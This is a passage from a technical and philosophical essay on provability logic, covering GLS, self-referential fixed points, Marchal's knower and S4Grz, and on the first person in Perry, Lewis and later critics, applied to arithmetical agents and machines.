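GLS contains everything in GL and □p → p for every p. It keeps modus ponens and substitution but drops necessitation. Solovay proved for PA that a formula belongs to GLS if and only if the resulting arithmetical sentence is true for every choice of sentences substituted for its variables. The theorem also holds for any sound agent.

GLS has to drop necessitation because any logic that combines it with factivity and Löb's principle is inconsistent. Necessitation is safe in GL because the agent proves every theorem of GL. In GLS, it would let us infer "the agent can prove this" from "this is true of the agent".

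These formulas belong to GLS but not to GL:

- ¬□⊥: the agent is consistent.
- □p → p: if the agent proves p, then p is true.
- ¬□¬□⊥: the agent cannot prove that it is consistent. GL contains only the conditional version, "if the agent is consistent, it cannot prove that it is".
- ¬□□⊥: the agent does not prove that it is inconsistent.

Membership in GLS can be tested in GL. A formula A belongs to GLS if and only if GL proves that A is implied by the assumptions □B → B, one for each part of A that has the form □B. For example, ¬□⊥ belongs to GLS because its only assumption is □⊥ → ⊥, which is equivalent to ¬□⊥.

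Since this test is a finite calculation, the agent can carry it out and prove, for example, that □p → p belongs to GLS. But it can't then prove □p → p for every sentence p, because to trust the test, the agent would have to believe that it is itself sound.

Rautenberg considers a formula outside GLS, ¬□(¬□⊥ → (¬□p ∧ ¬□¬p)). By Solovay's theorem, some sentence p makes it false, which means that PA proves "if PA is consistent, it neither proves p nor refutes p". J. Barkley Rosser had constructed such a sentence directly in 1936, to show that a consistent theory of this kind is incomplete even if it is unsound.

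### Sentences defined by their own provability

Gödel's sentence g satisfies g ↔ ¬□g and is equivalent to ¬□⊥, which does not refer to itself. In 1975 Dick de Jongh and Giovanni Sambin independently proved that every sentence that refers to itself only through its own provability is equivalent to one that does not refer to itself.

Let A(p) be a formula of GL in which p occurs only inside boxes, as in ¬□p or □(p → q). Then there is a formula D, containing only letters of A(p) other than p, such that GL proves D ↔ A(D). D is unique up to provable equivalence, since if GL also proves E ↔ A(E), then it proves D ↔ E. The diagonal lemma had already supplied a sentence equivalent to A of itself, but it built that sentence from a code number and didn't provide a solution free of self-reference or show that all solutions are equivalent.

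Rautenberg's recipe, which covers many simple cases, is to replace the box that contains p, together with its contents, by ⊤ (a fixed tautology), and then substitute the result for p in the original formula.

| Condition on p | With ⊤ in place of the box | Put in place of p | Solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| p ↔ ¬□p | ¬⊤, which is ⊥ | ¬□⊥ | ¬□⊥ |
| p ↔ □p | ⊤ | □⊤ | ⊤ |
| p ↔ □¬p | ⊤ | □¬⊤ | □⊥ |
| p ↔ (□p → q) | ⊤ → q, which is q | □q → q | □q → q |

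The condition p ↔ ¬□p describes Gödel's sentence, and its solution is ¬□⊥. To check this, we have to show that ¬□⊥ is equivalent to ¬□¬□⊥, or that □⊥ is equivalent to □¬□⊥. An agent that can prove ⊥ can prove anything, including ¬□⊥. For the other direction, ¬□⊥ is the same as □⊥ → ⊥, so □¬□⊥ → □⊥ is a case of Löb's principle.

Henkin's sentence satisfies p ↔ □p. The solution is ⊤, because the agent proves ⊤ and therefore □⊤. By Löb's theorem, every sentence that the agent proves equivalent to its own provability is a theorem, so all Henkin sentences are equivalent.

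A sentence p with p ↔ □¬p is true exactly when the agent refutes it. The solution is □⊥, which means that the agent is inconsistent. This follows from the equivalence of □⊥ and □¬□⊥, which also settled Gödel's case. If the agent is sound, the sentence is false, but the agent can't refute it, because it would then prove its own consistency.

The condition p ↔ (□p → q) describes the sentence k from the proof of Löb's theorem, where q is the sentence to be proved. Substituting □q → q for p on the right-hand side gives □(□q → q) → q. By Löb's principle, □(□q → q) implies □q, and the converse holds because q implies □q → q. The right-hand side is therefore equivalent to □q → q, so □q → q satisfies the condition. This makes k equivalent to □q → q, the premise of the theorem. If q is ⊥, the condition becomes the one for Gödel's sentence.

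Löb's theorem also explains why there is only one solution:

1. Suppose that GL proves both D ↔ A(D) and E ↔ A(E).
2. □(D ↔ E) → (A(D) ↔ A(E)). If the agent can prove D and E equivalent, it can exchange them inside any box.
3. □(D ↔ E) → (D ↔ E). This follows from lines 1 and 2.
4. D ↔ E. This is Löb's theorem applied to line 3.

Line 2 depends on the requirement that p occur only inside boxes. If D also occurred outside a box, □(D ↔ E) would not let us replace that occurrence with E, because the agent can't assume that what it proves is true.

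By the fixed-point theorem, an agent can define a sentence from the inside, using a condition on that sentence's own provability. The agent can prove that the condition has exactly one solution up to equivalence, and can compute that solution. But the solution is a sentence about what the agent can prove, and it does not define the agent as "I". The theorem also applies only to propositional formulas. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Franco Montagna showed in 1984 that it fails for the straightforward version of GL with quantifiers.

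### The knower and S4

In 1933 Gödel remarked that one could read the box of the modal logic now called S4 as provability. S4 contains □p → p, so its box cannot mean provability in a fixed theory such as PA, because PA would then prove its own consistency. Logicians later found a notion that obeys S4 and that PA can express sentence by sentence. For each sentence p, Kp is □p ∧ p, which means that the agent proves p and p is true. Marchal later proposed K, the knower, as a model of the first person.

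The principles of S4 follow from GL when K takes the place of the box:

- K(p → q) → (Kp → Kq). The left-hand side provides □(p → q) and p → q. Together with □p and p, they yield □q and q.
- Kp → p. This holds because p is one half of Kp.
- Kp → KKp. Written out, KKp is □(□p ∧ p) ∧ (□p ∧ p). The right half is Kp, and the left half follows from □p by line 4 of the derivation of □p → □□p.
- From p, infer Kp. If p is a theorem, then by necessitation so is □p, and hence □p ∧ p.

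Everything a sound agent proves is true, so □p ("p is provable") and Kp ("p is known", meaning provable and true) hold for exactly the same sentences, and □p ↔ Kp belongs to GLS. But the equivalence doesn't belong to GL, because the agent can't prove it for every sentence. To prove □p ↔ Kp, the agent must prove □p → p, and by Löb's theorem it can do this only if it can prove p.

The difference matters when the agent reasons about its own consistency. K(¬□⊥) is □¬□⊥ ∧ ¬□⊥, and the two conjuncts contradict each other because GL contains □¬□⊥ → □⊥. The agent therefore proves ¬K(¬□⊥), "I do not know that I am consistent". It can argue that if it is inconsistent, "I am consistent" is false and so cannot be known, and if it is consistent, it has no proof of its consistency. But it cannot prove ¬□¬□⊥, "I cannot prove that I am consistent", because an inconsistent agent proves everything, and the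 agent cannot rule out that it is inconsistent.

The sentence K□⊥, "I know that I am inconsistent", expands to □□⊥ ∧ □⊥, which is equivalent to □⊥ because □⊥ implies □□⊥. So "I do not know that I am inconsistent" is equivalent to ¬□⊥, which is true of a consistent agent but not provable by it. The agent therefore lacks this knowledge and does not know that it lacks it. Many logicians accept the principle ¬Kp → K¬Kp, which distinguishes S5 from S4, for an ideal knower, but this example shows that it is false for K.

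An unsound agent can conclude that it knows every truth. PA with the axiom "PA proves a contradiction" proves □⊥, so it proves □p for every p, and therefore Kp ↔ p. The definition of K is the same as before, and the equivalence follows from the agent's false belief about its proofs.

### Grzegorczyk's axiom

K also obeys a principle that S4 lacks, named after the logician Andrzej Grzegorczyk:

K(K(p → Kp) → p) → p.

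It is hard to put this into plain English, but trees make it easier to understand. Kp is true at a point if p is true there and at every point above. S4 also allows arrangements that are not trees, such as two points a and b, each of which counts as above the other. Let p be true at a and false at b:

1. At a, p is true but Kp is false, since b is above a. So p → Kp is false at a.
2. K(p → Kp) is then false at both points, because a is above b as well as being one of the points itself.
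3. K(p → Kp) → p is therefore true at both points, and so is K(K(p → Kp) → p).
4. But p is false at b, so Grzegorczyk's axiom is false there.

This counterexample can't arise in a tree, where two different points are never above each other. *Modal Translation of Substructural Logics* (2018) states that S4 with Grzegorczyk's axiom (S4Grz) is strictly stronger than S4 and is not contained in S5. The points a and b show why, since both S4 and S5 allow them.

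GL also directly implies that K obeys the axiom. If X stands for K(p → Kp) → p, the axiom is KX → p.

1. KX → □KX. This follows from KX → KKX, because □KX is one half of KKX.
2. □(KX → p) → (KX → □p). Given KX, line 1 supplies □KX, and distributing the box over the arrow yields □p.
3. □p → □(p → Kp). If the agent can prove p, it can prove Kp, and therefore also p → Kp.
4. □(KX → p) → (KX → p). Assume □(KX → p) and KX, and suppose that p is false. By lines 2 and 3, □(p → Kp) holds. Because p is false, p → Kp is true as well, so K(p → Kp) holds. Since KX implies X, p follows, contrary to the supposition.
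5. KX → p. This is Löb's theorem applied to line 4.

K cannot satisfy Löb's principle itself. Grzegorczyk's axiom is what Löb's principle for □ contributes to the logic of K.

### One logic for what is true and what the agent can prove

A formula built from letters, the connectives and K belongs to S4Grz if and only if replacing each Kp with □p ∧ p gives a formula that belongs to GL. *Mathematical semantics of intuitionistic logic* (2015) credits this result to Robert Goldblatt, George Boolos, and Kuznetsov and Muravitsky. Together with Solovay's theorem, it means that S4Grz contains exactly the laws of K that the agent can prove for every choice of sentences for the letters.

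This gave Gödel's idea of 1933 a precise form. He had used S4 to interpret intuitionistic logic, in which asserting a sentence requires a proof of it, by putting a box in front of parts of each intuitionistic formula. *Modal Translation of Substructural Logics* notes that Grzegorczyk showed that the same translation works for S4Grz. Since K obeys S4Grz, the laws of intuitionistic logic correspond to laws about the sentences that are true and that an agent such as PA proves.

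Saitou and Noguchi verified in Lean that a formula whose only modal operator is K belongs to GLS if and only if it belongs to GL. So K, unlike □, has no second, larger logic containing laws that are true but that the agent can't prove.

Everything in GL is also in GLS, so only one direction needs an argument. If a formula about K is not in GL, then it is false at the root of some finite tree.

1. Below the root, add a copy of it, with the same letters true, then another copy below that, and so on. The copies agree with the root about every formula built with K. Kp depends on the point itself and the points above, and a copy adds nothing there except more points like the root.
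2. The formula is therefore false at every copy.
3. By the test for GLS, only finitely many assumptions □B → B are relevant to the formula. Say there are n of them, and make n copies, so that the chain has n + 1 points including the root.
4. Each assumption can fail at only one point of the chain. Where it fails, B is false, so □B is false at every lower point, and □B → B is true there.
5. At least one of the n + 1 points therefore makes all n assumptions true and the formula false. So the formula is not in GLS.

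The argument would not work for a formula about □ alone, because □⊥ is true at the top of a tree but false at a copy placed below that point.

Marchal, who writes G and G* for GL and GLS, considers this result important. In his reply to Knight (2013) in the online discussion *The 12 systems*, he lists several notions built from provability, and K is the only one for which the provable and the true laws coincide. However, the result covers only laws that hold for every p, not every truth about what the agent knows. For example, the sentence "I do not know that I am inconsistent" is true of a sound agent, but the agent cannot prove it. This does not conflict with the result, because "I do not know p" is not true for every p.

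### Why p ↔ ¬Kp has no solution

Gödel's condition p ↔ ¬□p has exactly one solution. Replacing the box with K gives the condition behind the Knower paradox, p ↔ ¬Kp, which expands to p ↔ ¬(□p ∧ p). The fixed-point theorem does not apply to this condition because, on the right side, p now occurs outside the box as well as inside it.

A consistent agent cannot prove p ↔ ¬Kp for any sentence p. K satisfies factivity and the rule from p to Kp, so if the agent proved such a sentence, the Knower argument would lead it to prove both ¬Kp and Kp.

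From outside, the condition p ↔ ¬Kp has infinitely many solutions. If p is false, ¬Kp is true and the condition fails. If p is true, the condition reduces to ¬□p. The condition is therefore equivalent to p ∧ ¬□p, so every true sentence that the agent cannot prove satisfies it. One such sentence is ¬□⊥, which expresses the agent's consistency. The agent can prove the right-hand side of the condition for this sentence, ¬K(¬□⊥), but cannot prove the left-hand side, ¬□⊥.

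The positive version, p ↔ Kp, has too many solutions, even counting only those the agent can prove. It is equivalent to p → □p, which the agent proves for ⊤, for ⊥, and for every sentence of the form □q. A sentence that is "true exactly when I know it" could therefore be a tautology or a contradiction, whereas p ↔ □p has only the solution ⊤.

The diagonal lemma does not provide a solution to p ↔ ¬Kp either, because K is an operator and not a formula with a variable for codes.

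## The word "I" and what formal self-reference leaves out, 1979 onward

An agent that proves ¬K(¬□⊥) has proved something about the theory that Bew describes. The natural English translation is "I do not know that I am consistent", but no symbol in the formula corresponds to the word "I". This matters only if "I" contributes something that an accurate description leaves out, and two papers from 1979 argue that it does.

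### The shopper and the two gods

In *The Problem of the Essential Indexical*, Perry (1979) recalls following a trail of sugar around a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn sack to tell him he was making a mess. The trail grew thicker with each trip around the counter. Eventually Perry realised that he was the shopper he was looking for, and he stopped to rearrange the sack in his own cart.

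Perry had believed from the start that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess. That belief was true, and it was about him. He stopped because he formed a new belief, which he would express as "I am making a mess". Perry argues that no other way of referring to himself can replace "I" in explaining why he stopped. Believing "John Perry is making a mess" would have made him stop only if he also believed "I am John Perry". A longer description has the same defect, and it can also be wrong. Suppose he thinks of himself as the only bearded philosopher in a Safeway store west of the Mississippi, but has forgotten that he shaved and went to a different supermarket. The description doesn't fit him, yet he is still right to think "I am making a mess". Pointing doesn't help either. If he saw himself in a mirror and took the reflection for another shopper, he could point and truly say "he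 is making a mess", but he would walk faster to catch up with that shopper instead of stopping.

Indexicals are words like "I" and "now", whose reference depends on who uses them and when. Perry's solution distinguishes what a person believes from the state the person is in when believing it. Everyone who is ready to say "I am making a mess" is in the same belief state, which is why they all look in their carts, but each believes something about a different person. Other people can believe of John Perry that he is making a mess, but only Perry can believe it by being in that state.

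In *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se*, Lewis (1979) describes two gods who live in the same possible world and know exactly which world it is. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, and the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts. Lewis takes a proposition to be a set of possible worlds, so the gods know every true proposition. But neither knows which of the two gods he is. If one of them found out, he would gain knowledge without learning a new proposition.

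Lewis concludes that the objects of belief are properties that people ascribe to themselves. The god who learns who he is ascribes to himself the property of living on the tallest mountain. Ordinary beliefs are self-ascriptions too. To believe that a certain glue dissolves in acetone is to ascribe to oneself the property of living in a world where it does.

These cases suggest a test for any proposed definition of a first-person notion. If someone can know exactly which things the definition applies to and still fail to realise that it applies to him, the definition is a third-person description, however accurate. Perry's account of belief states also requires that the same notion pick out different thinkers when different thinkers use it.

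### The sceptical reply

Some philosophers think there is nothing special about de se thoughts. Stokke separates two claims they might deny. One is that these thoughts are necessary for intentional action, and the other is that they require a new account of belief.

Cappelen and Dever (2017), in *Action Without the First Person Perspective*, deny that action requires first-person beliefs. In their example, François is about to be shot and ducks under a table. The usual explanation includes the beliefs "I am François" and "I am about to be shot". Cappelen and Dever instead say that François ducks because he believes that François is about to be shot, wants François not to be shot, and believes that François will not be shot if François ducks.

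François ducks, but other people in the room who have the same beliefs and the same desire may not. To explain this, Cappelen and Dever propose one model in which each agent has a stock of actions it can perform, and acts whenever one of its intentions matches something in the stock. Many people may intend that François duck, but only François can carry out this intention by moving his own body. In another example, the absent-minded head of a company keeps no track of where he or anything else is. His assistants monitor his brain and bring him a phone when he wants to make a call. Cappelen and Dever are attacking a claim of necessity, so one possible counterexample is enough, and they don't claim that people really act in these ways.

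I find this convincing about action. Something has to connect François's intentions to his body, but he doesn't need a belief about that connection. The same is true of a theorem-proving program whose conclusions drive a motor. It can act on what it proves about "unit 7" if the wires run to unit 7, even if it can't represent that it is unit 7.

The sceptics also have an explanation of why "I" resists replacement. According to a review of Cappelen and Dever's *The Inessential Indexical* (2013) in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, they argue that explanations of action generally fail when one name replaces another for the same thing. Suppose someone wants to warn Samuel Clemens of any danger and learns that Mark Twain is in danger. He does nothing until he discovers that Clemens is Twain. Nobody infers that thoughts about Clemens are a special kind of thought. Morgan (2023) illustrates the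 sceptical view with the category "mammals native to Wyoming or France". Its members share important features, such as warm blood, but only because all mammals have them.

Ruth Millikan had already questioned the link with action in *The Myth of the Essential Indexical* (1990), arguing that acting does not generally require taking account of the relation between an indexical and its referent. Ofra Magidor joined the criticism in *The Myth of the De Se* (2015), and in a talk on the same theme Magidor concentrates on Lewis's claim that sets of worlds cannot serve as the objects of belief. In *Are There Essential Indexicals?* (2022), Perry explains what he had meant by an essential indexical and maintains that there are some.

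Lewis's example of the gods is less decisive than it seems, because he counts sentences that are true in the same possible worlds as expressing the same proposition. "2 + 2 = 4" and "123 + 456 = 579" are both true in all worlds, so they express the same proposition. Lewis knows about this problem and sets it aside. As a result, anyone who knows one truth of arithmetic knows every true proposition that arithmetic can express, including the consistency of PA if PA is consistent. A god could therefore know every true proposition and still be ignorant of many things that have nothing to do with who he is. The sceptic can say that not knowing which god one is is just another example of this kind of ignorance.

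The test does not depend on which side of this dispute is right. Both sides accept that Perry failed to realise something in the supermarket, but they disagree about whether such failures form a special kind. For an arithmetical agent, we should therefore distinguish between failing to see that two descriptions fit the same theory and failing to see that a description fits the agent itself.

### What makes a sentence about itself

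The diagonal lemma supplies Gödel's sentence g, which is often paraphrased as "I am not provable". The lemma guarantees only that the agent proves g ↔ ¬□g, and such an equivalence is not enough to make a sentence refer to itself. The agent also proves 0 = 0 ↔ □(0 = 0), because it proves both sides, but 0 = 0 is about the number zero.

In 2014 Volker Halbach and Albert Visser examined a stricter criterion, which they traced to Georg Kreisel and Leon Henkin. A sentence ascribes a property P to itself if it has the form P(t), where t is an expression that denotes the sentence's own code. This requires adding symbols for operations such as substitution to the language, so that t can describe how to construct the sentence. Even then, what such a sentence amounts to depends on which formula expresses P. Kreisel had shown in 1953 that some sentences "stating their own provability" are provable and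 others refutable. Here is a simple example of a refutable one:

1. Choose t so that it denotes the code of the sentence "t ≠ t and Bew(t)". Call this sentence s. The agent refutes s, because t = t.
2. Let Bew°(x) be the formula "x ≠ t and Bew(x)". It differs from Bew only in excluding s. A consistent agent doesn't prove s anyway, so Bew° and Bew are true of exactly the same sentences.
3. The sentence s is Bew°(t). By the criterion, it ascribes provability to itself, in the sense of Bew°, and yet the agent refutes it.

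Löb's theorem does not apply here because Bew° does not satisfy the conditions of Hilbert, Bernays and Löb. The example looks contrived, since t appears both in the definition of Bew° and in the sentence. Balthasar Grabmayr, Halbach and Lingyuan Ye later proposed restrictions on the coding and on how such sentences are constructed, which exclude Kreisel's refutable sentences but allow Gödel's construction.

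Whatever its outcome, this debate is about how a sentence refers to a sentence. Even at best, t is a description that refers to the same thing for everyone who uses it. Theorems about g in PA and in a stronger theory are about the same sentence, whereas two people who say "I" refer to two different people. Nothing in g changes its reference depending on who uses it, and g isn't about the agent anyway. Bew comes closer to being about the agent, because it at least describes what the agent proves.

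### Two descriptions of the same agent

In 1960 Solomon Feferman showed that an agent can prove its own consistency under one description of its axioms but not under another. His construction uses the fact that, for each particular number n, PA proves that its axioms with codes up to n are consistent. PA can't prove this for all n at once, because that would amount to proving its own consistency.

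Call an axiom a of PA *approved* if the axioms of PA with codes up to that of a are consistent with one another. Let Bew*(x) be the formula "there is a proof of the sentence with code x that uses only approved axioms", and write □*p for Bew* applied to the code of p. If PA is consistent, then so is every part of it, so all its axioms are approved. Bew* is then true of exactly the sentences that PA proves, just as Bew is. But PA can also prove that no contradiction follows from the approved axioms:

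1. Suppose there is a proof of ⊥ from approved axioms. PA can show that logic alone yields no contradiction, so the proof uses at least one axiom.
2. The proof uses finitely many axioms. Let a be the one with the largest code.
3. Every axiom in the proof has a code no larger than that of a, so the axioms up to a are inconsistent.
4. Then a is not approved, contrary to the supposition.

So PA proves ¬□*⊥, although it can't prove ¬□⊥. This doesn't contradict Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, because Bew* violates one of the theorem's conditions, □*p → □*□*p. To confirm that something is a proof in the sense of Bew, the agent only has to check finitely many lines. For Bew*, the agent must also establish that the axioms are approved, which is a claim about every possible proof from the axioms up to a certain point.

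Feferman distinguished results that depend only on which sentences a formula picks out from results, such as the second incompleteness theorem, that also depend on how it picks them out. If the agent is consistent, Bew and Bew* apply to the same sentences, but the agent cannot prove that they do. If it could, it could turn its proof of ¬□*⊥ into a proof of ¬□⊥, which the theorem rules out.

Suppose the agent asks, "Can I prove that I am consistent?" The answer is yes if it takes Bew* to describe its own proving and no if it takes Bew. One good reason to prefer Bew is that it matches how the agent actually checks an axiom, by inspecting its form. But only someone who already knows how the agent works can use this reason. The agent can derive what follows from either formula, but "this one describes me" is not among its theorems. Schwarz conceded a similar gap in his argument about people's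 mathematical beliefs.

The sceptics could welcome this example. Bew and Bew* resemble "Clemens" and "Twain". The agent fails to connect them, but so would a different agent that proves the same theorems, so the failure doesn't depend on whether they describe the agent itself.

Yet learning that the two formulas agree would not give the agent a first-person notion. Suppose an agent accepts every true sentence of arithmetic, including every truth about what each formal theory proves, however one describes its axioms. Another agent could accept the same sentences, and neither could work out from them which theory it had started from or which machine it was. They would be in much the same position as Lewis's gods. By this test, Bew is an accurate third-person description. The knower Kp contains Bew, so the same test applies to Marchal's proposal that the knower is the first person.

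### Whether a machine can use "I"

Baker (1981), in *Why Computers Can't Act*, argues that giving a machine the word "I" would not fill the gap, because a computer's "I" is only another name for the computer.

Baker's example of what is missing is a millionaire, J. Johnson, who loses his memory and ends up working on a sheep farm in Vermont. He reads in the newspaper that the missing J. Johnson's fortune has collapsed, and at about the same time he wins the lottery. He now believes "I am wealthy" and also that J. Johnson is poor. Baker claims that nothing similar can happen to a computer. If a computer C prints "I am in state S", we lose nothing by reporting it as "C is in state S". She adds that a program could answer questions about itself correctly in the third person and yet systematically describe some other computer whenever it used "I". A self-conscious person cannot be wrong about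 whom she means by "I", even when she is wrong about something like her height.

Baker gives little reason to think that every computer must be like this. Suppose a machine receives the message "unit 7 is overheating" but slows down only after it reads its own label and matches it to the message. Until then it has the information and doesn't act on it, like Perry following the sugar. To explain what the machine does, we have to distinguish its information about unit 7 from its information about itself, which is the distinction Baker says computers lack. Her criterion therefore fails to separate machines from people, although the example doesn't show that the machine is self-conscious. The example also shows that the missing element need not be a new formula, because a link between a label and the machine's own controls is what changes its behaviour.

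### First-person properties from undecidable sentences

In *Can Machines Have First-Person Properties?* (2001), Sharlow looks for the first person in a property of an information-processing system that is hidden from outside observers but accessible, in some sense, to the system.

He starts with a measure called monitor depth. A system has monitor depth n if it contains a chain of n subsystems, each of which passes some of its output to the next. The same subsystem may occur more than once in the chain, so a system with a feedback loop has monitor depth n for every n, because the chain can go around the loop any number of times.

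Sharlow then takes a theory T that contains all the mathematics used in science. Let m be the smallest code of a sentence that T neither proves nor refutes, and let F be that sentence. A number has property P if it is m and F is true, and property Q if it is m and F is false. So exactly one of P and Q applies to m, but T can't prove which. A system has property A if it has monitor depth n for each n with property P, and property B if it has monitor depth n for each n with property Q.

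According to Sharlow, a system with a feedback loop has either A or B, but observation and the mathematics in T cannot together reveal which. Brains have many feedback loops. Suppose a man who sees red for the first time reports a property unlike anything a scientist could find in his brain. Sharlow replies that the man's brain does have such a property, and that it helped to produce the report, because a brain without it would also lack the feedback loops that vision requires. To avoid singling out one of many similar properties, Sharlow identifies what the man reports with the combination of them all.

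This result does not follow from the definitions. If F is false, no number has the property P, so any system trivially has monitor depth n "for each n with the property P". If F is true, a system with a feedback loop still has A, because it has every monitor depth. So such a system has A in either case, and B by the same reasoning. Anyone can prove this without knowing whether F is true.

We can repair the definition by requiring monitor depth n for *some* n with the property P. A system with a feedback loop then has A exactly when F is true. But A then adds only a mathematical fact to the feedback loop, and that fact is the same for a brain as for a television set, which Sharlow notes also contains feedback loops. The system also has no privileged access to this fact. A brain that reasons with the mathematics in T can't decide whether F is true, while an observer who uses a stronger theory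 might. Sharlow acknowledges that the brain has access to the property only in the strained sense that it could not behave as it does without the property, but in that sense the brain also has access to the fact that 7 is prime.

### A machine that reads its own blueprint

*Self-Reference, Self-Representation, and the Logic of Intentionality* (Szangolies, 2021) begins with a problem about mental images. If seeing an apple means having a picture of it in the head, something in the head must look at the picture, and that viewer would need a picture of its own, and so on. Szangolies proposes to stop this regress with a representation that uses itself.

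Szangolies's model is John von Neumann's self-reproducing machine. It has three parts: a constructor that builds whatever a tape describes, a duplicator that copies the tape, and a supervisor that runs one after the other. When the tape describes these three parts, the machine builds another copy of them and supplies it with a copy of the tape. The constructor follows the tape as instructions and the duplicator copies it as mere text, so the machine doesn't need to contain a smaller machine. Szangolies imagines such patterns reproducing in a brain, with the senses altering the tape so that each new generation carries information about the surroundings.

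The machine can also prove theorems about itself from its tape, and it performs an action only if it proves that doing so will lead to its goal or leave the world unchanged. Let a be the sentence "the machine performs this action", and let q be "the goal is reached or nothing changes". The rule is then

a ↔ □(a → q).

Since a occurs only inside the box, the fixed-point theorem of de Jongh and Sambin applies, and the solution is □q. Substituting □q for a on the right-hand side confirms this, because it gives □(□q → q), which is equivalent to □q by Löb's principle. Szangolies takes the disappearance of a to show how self-reference turns into reference to the world, so that a machine reaching for an apple is in a state about getting food.

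Because this solution does not mention the action, the rule permits either every action or none for a given q. If the machine can prove that it will get food or that nothing will change, the rule lets it overturn the table as well as grab the apple. Szangolies counts the absence of the action as an advantage, because people are usually conscious of the world and not of the mental patterns they are building. But a belief that guides action has to favour some actions over others.

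Szangolies brings in subjective experience through a different argument, about a box with four switches and three lamps. If "up" and "on" stand for 1, the box adds two numbers, and one of its states represents 2 + 1 = 3. If they stand for 0, the same state pairs the inputs 1 and 2 with the output 4. The wiring doesn't determine which computation the box performs, so Szangolies concludes that something beyond structure must. He identifies it with intrinsic properties, which we encounter as the felt qualities of experience. He compares structure to the axioms of a theory, and intrinsic properties to a model, a domain of objects in which the axioms hold. PA leaves some sentences undecided, but every model of PA makes each of them true or false. In the same way, he suggests, intrinsic properties can permit an action when the machine's proofs can't.

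The comparison fails for □q, the sentence at issue. □q is true exactly when the machine has a proof of q, and in that case it can also prove □q. In some models of PA, □q holds although PA doesn't prove q, but the "proof" in such a model is not a finite sequence of sentences, and no machine could act on it. Whether the machine has a proof depends only on its axioms and rules, so intrinsic properties make no difference.

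Von Neumann's machine also fails the test that Perry's and Lewis's cases suggest. Given a tape that describes another machine, it builds that machine by the same steps it uses to copy itself. Its own tape is special only because it describes the machine reading it, and the machine can read the whole tape without registering that it is the machine described. Szangolies similarly warns that being able to print or inspect its own source code does not give a program knowledge of its own self.

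## Marchal's proposal that the first person is the knower, 1994 to 2017

Marchal agrees that a machine can read its own blueprint without having a first-person notion of itself. He starts from the machine's beliefs, considers only the true ones, and identifies the first person with the one who holds them, whom he calls the knower. He does not try to add a word for "I" to the machine's language. He worked this out in a technical report of 1994 and a thesis of 1998. His fullest informal account is in *The Amoeba's Secret* (Marchal 2023), the English translation of a book he finished in 2000.

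### From provability to the knower

An agent like PA proves a sentence that we naturally read as "if I am consistent, I cannot prove that I am consistent". In *Re: Lobian Machine*, a message to an online discussion group, Marchal (2005) points out that this "I" is a third-person self-reference. In the book he adds that the machine's description of itself would fit a duplicate equally well.

Marchal (2004) introduces the next step as an assumption in *Re: Modern Physical theory as a basis for Ethical and Existential Nihilism*, with the words "Accepting the idea that the first person is the knower". The book calls the first person "the subject of knowledge" and then turns directly to what knowledge requires. We say that Dominique believes the Earth is flat, but never that Dominique knows it, so knowledge must be factive. Provability can't serve as knowledge here, because the agent does not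 prove □p → p for every p.

Marchal therefore borrows from Plato's *Theaetetus*, in which Theaetetus suggests that knowledge is true opinion, and later that it is true opinion with an account of why it is true. Marchal replaces opinion with provability, so knowing p means "p is provable and p is true". The machine has no formula for "is true", so Marchal writes p itself and defines Kp as □p ∧ p.

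By the Knower paradox, no formula C(x) exists for which a consistent agent proves C(code of p) ↔ Kp for every p. Marchal concludes that the knower is "unnameable by itself", and compares this with the mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer's account of consciousness. He also concludes that the knower "cannot really believe he is any third person nameable machine", and suggests this could explain why people hesitate to accept an artificial body.

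Part of this does follow. Let m be any machine the agent can describe, and let □ₘp mean that m proves p. If the agent proved Kp ↔ □ₘp for every p, □ₘ would be the formula that the paradox rules out. So the agent can't prove that what it knows is exactly what m proves, even when m is the agent itself.

But "cannot really believe" suggests more than that. When m is the agent under its usual description, the agent proves Kp ↔ (□ₘp ∧ p) for every p, because the two sides are the same sentence. It therefore accepts, case by case, that it knows exactly the truths that m proves. It cannot establish that m proves only truths, but it has no grounds for denying this either, since a sound agent never refutes Kp ↔ □p. So it has no more reason to refuse the artificial body than to accept it.

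The theorem works better as a reply to those who use Gödel against machines. One such argument is that arithmetic cannot express knowledge, so a machine cannot know anything. Marchal answers that the proof applies to any human or machine that tries to define knowledge. People know things without having a definition of knowledge, and a machine could too.

### What the knower can prove about its own consistency

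A consistent agent can't prove ¬□⊥, "I do not believe a contradiction", but it can prove ¬K⊥, "I do not know a contradiction". By the rule that infers Kp from p, it can also prove that it knows this. So neither the second incompleteness theorem nor Löb's theorem seems to apply to the knower.

Written out, ¬K⊥ is ¬(□⊥ ∧ ⊥). The second conjunct is false, so the conjunction is false whatever □⊥ means. We could replace "is provable" with "has an even code" and the sentence would still be a tautology. Löb's theorem fails for K for the same reason. The agent can prove K⊥ → ⊥ from logic alone, so proving it does not yield a proof of ⊥.

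The agent learns nothing about its proofs from this knowledge. An inconsistent agent believes ⊥ but doesn't know it, because ⊥ isn't true. Similarly, someone can say that everything he knows is true without saying how many of his beliefs are false. The knower does no better than the believer on questions about the agent's proofs, since the agent proves ¬K(¬□⊥), which means that it doesn't know it is consistent.

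### The traveller's diary

The earlier, informal definition made the first person the content of the teleported traveller's diary. Marchal then duplicates the traveller. A machine in Brussels scans and destroys him, and two others rebuild him, one in Washington and one in Moscow. An observer records that the traveller is now in both cities, but each of the two copies of his diary names only one.

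Before the journey the traveller can predict, as an observer would, that people will be able to reach him in both cities, but not which city he will find himself writing down. Marchal calls this first-person indeterminacy, and stresses that nothing in the experiment happens by chance.

K alone does not capture what is in the diary, because two copies with the same axioms have the same provability formula and so the same K. Each copy needs a new belief to distinguish it from the other. Marchal provides for this by treating a person as a consistent set of beliefs and the journey as the addition of one more, such as "I did arrive in Helsinki". But this sentence contains "I", which the language of arithmetic lacks. If we replace the sentence with "copy 1 is in Washington", both copies can accept it without learning where they are. The formal notion therefore needs the first person as an input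 where the diaries begin to differ.

The two accounts also differ on error. In another of Marchal's experiments, a computer simulates Moscow so accurately that a traveller rebuilt inside the simulation can't tell the difference. The traveller writes "I am in Moscow" in his diary. The entry is false, but it is part of his first-person view because it is in his diary. K excludes it because K applies only to truths. One could say that the traveller knows only that he *seems* to be in Moscow, but then "seems to me" expresses the first-person view, and K does not explain it.

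A diary is also a finite text that anyone can copy, so an agent could define its content by listing the sentences. K's undefinability therefore does not come from the diary.

### Betting and correct betting

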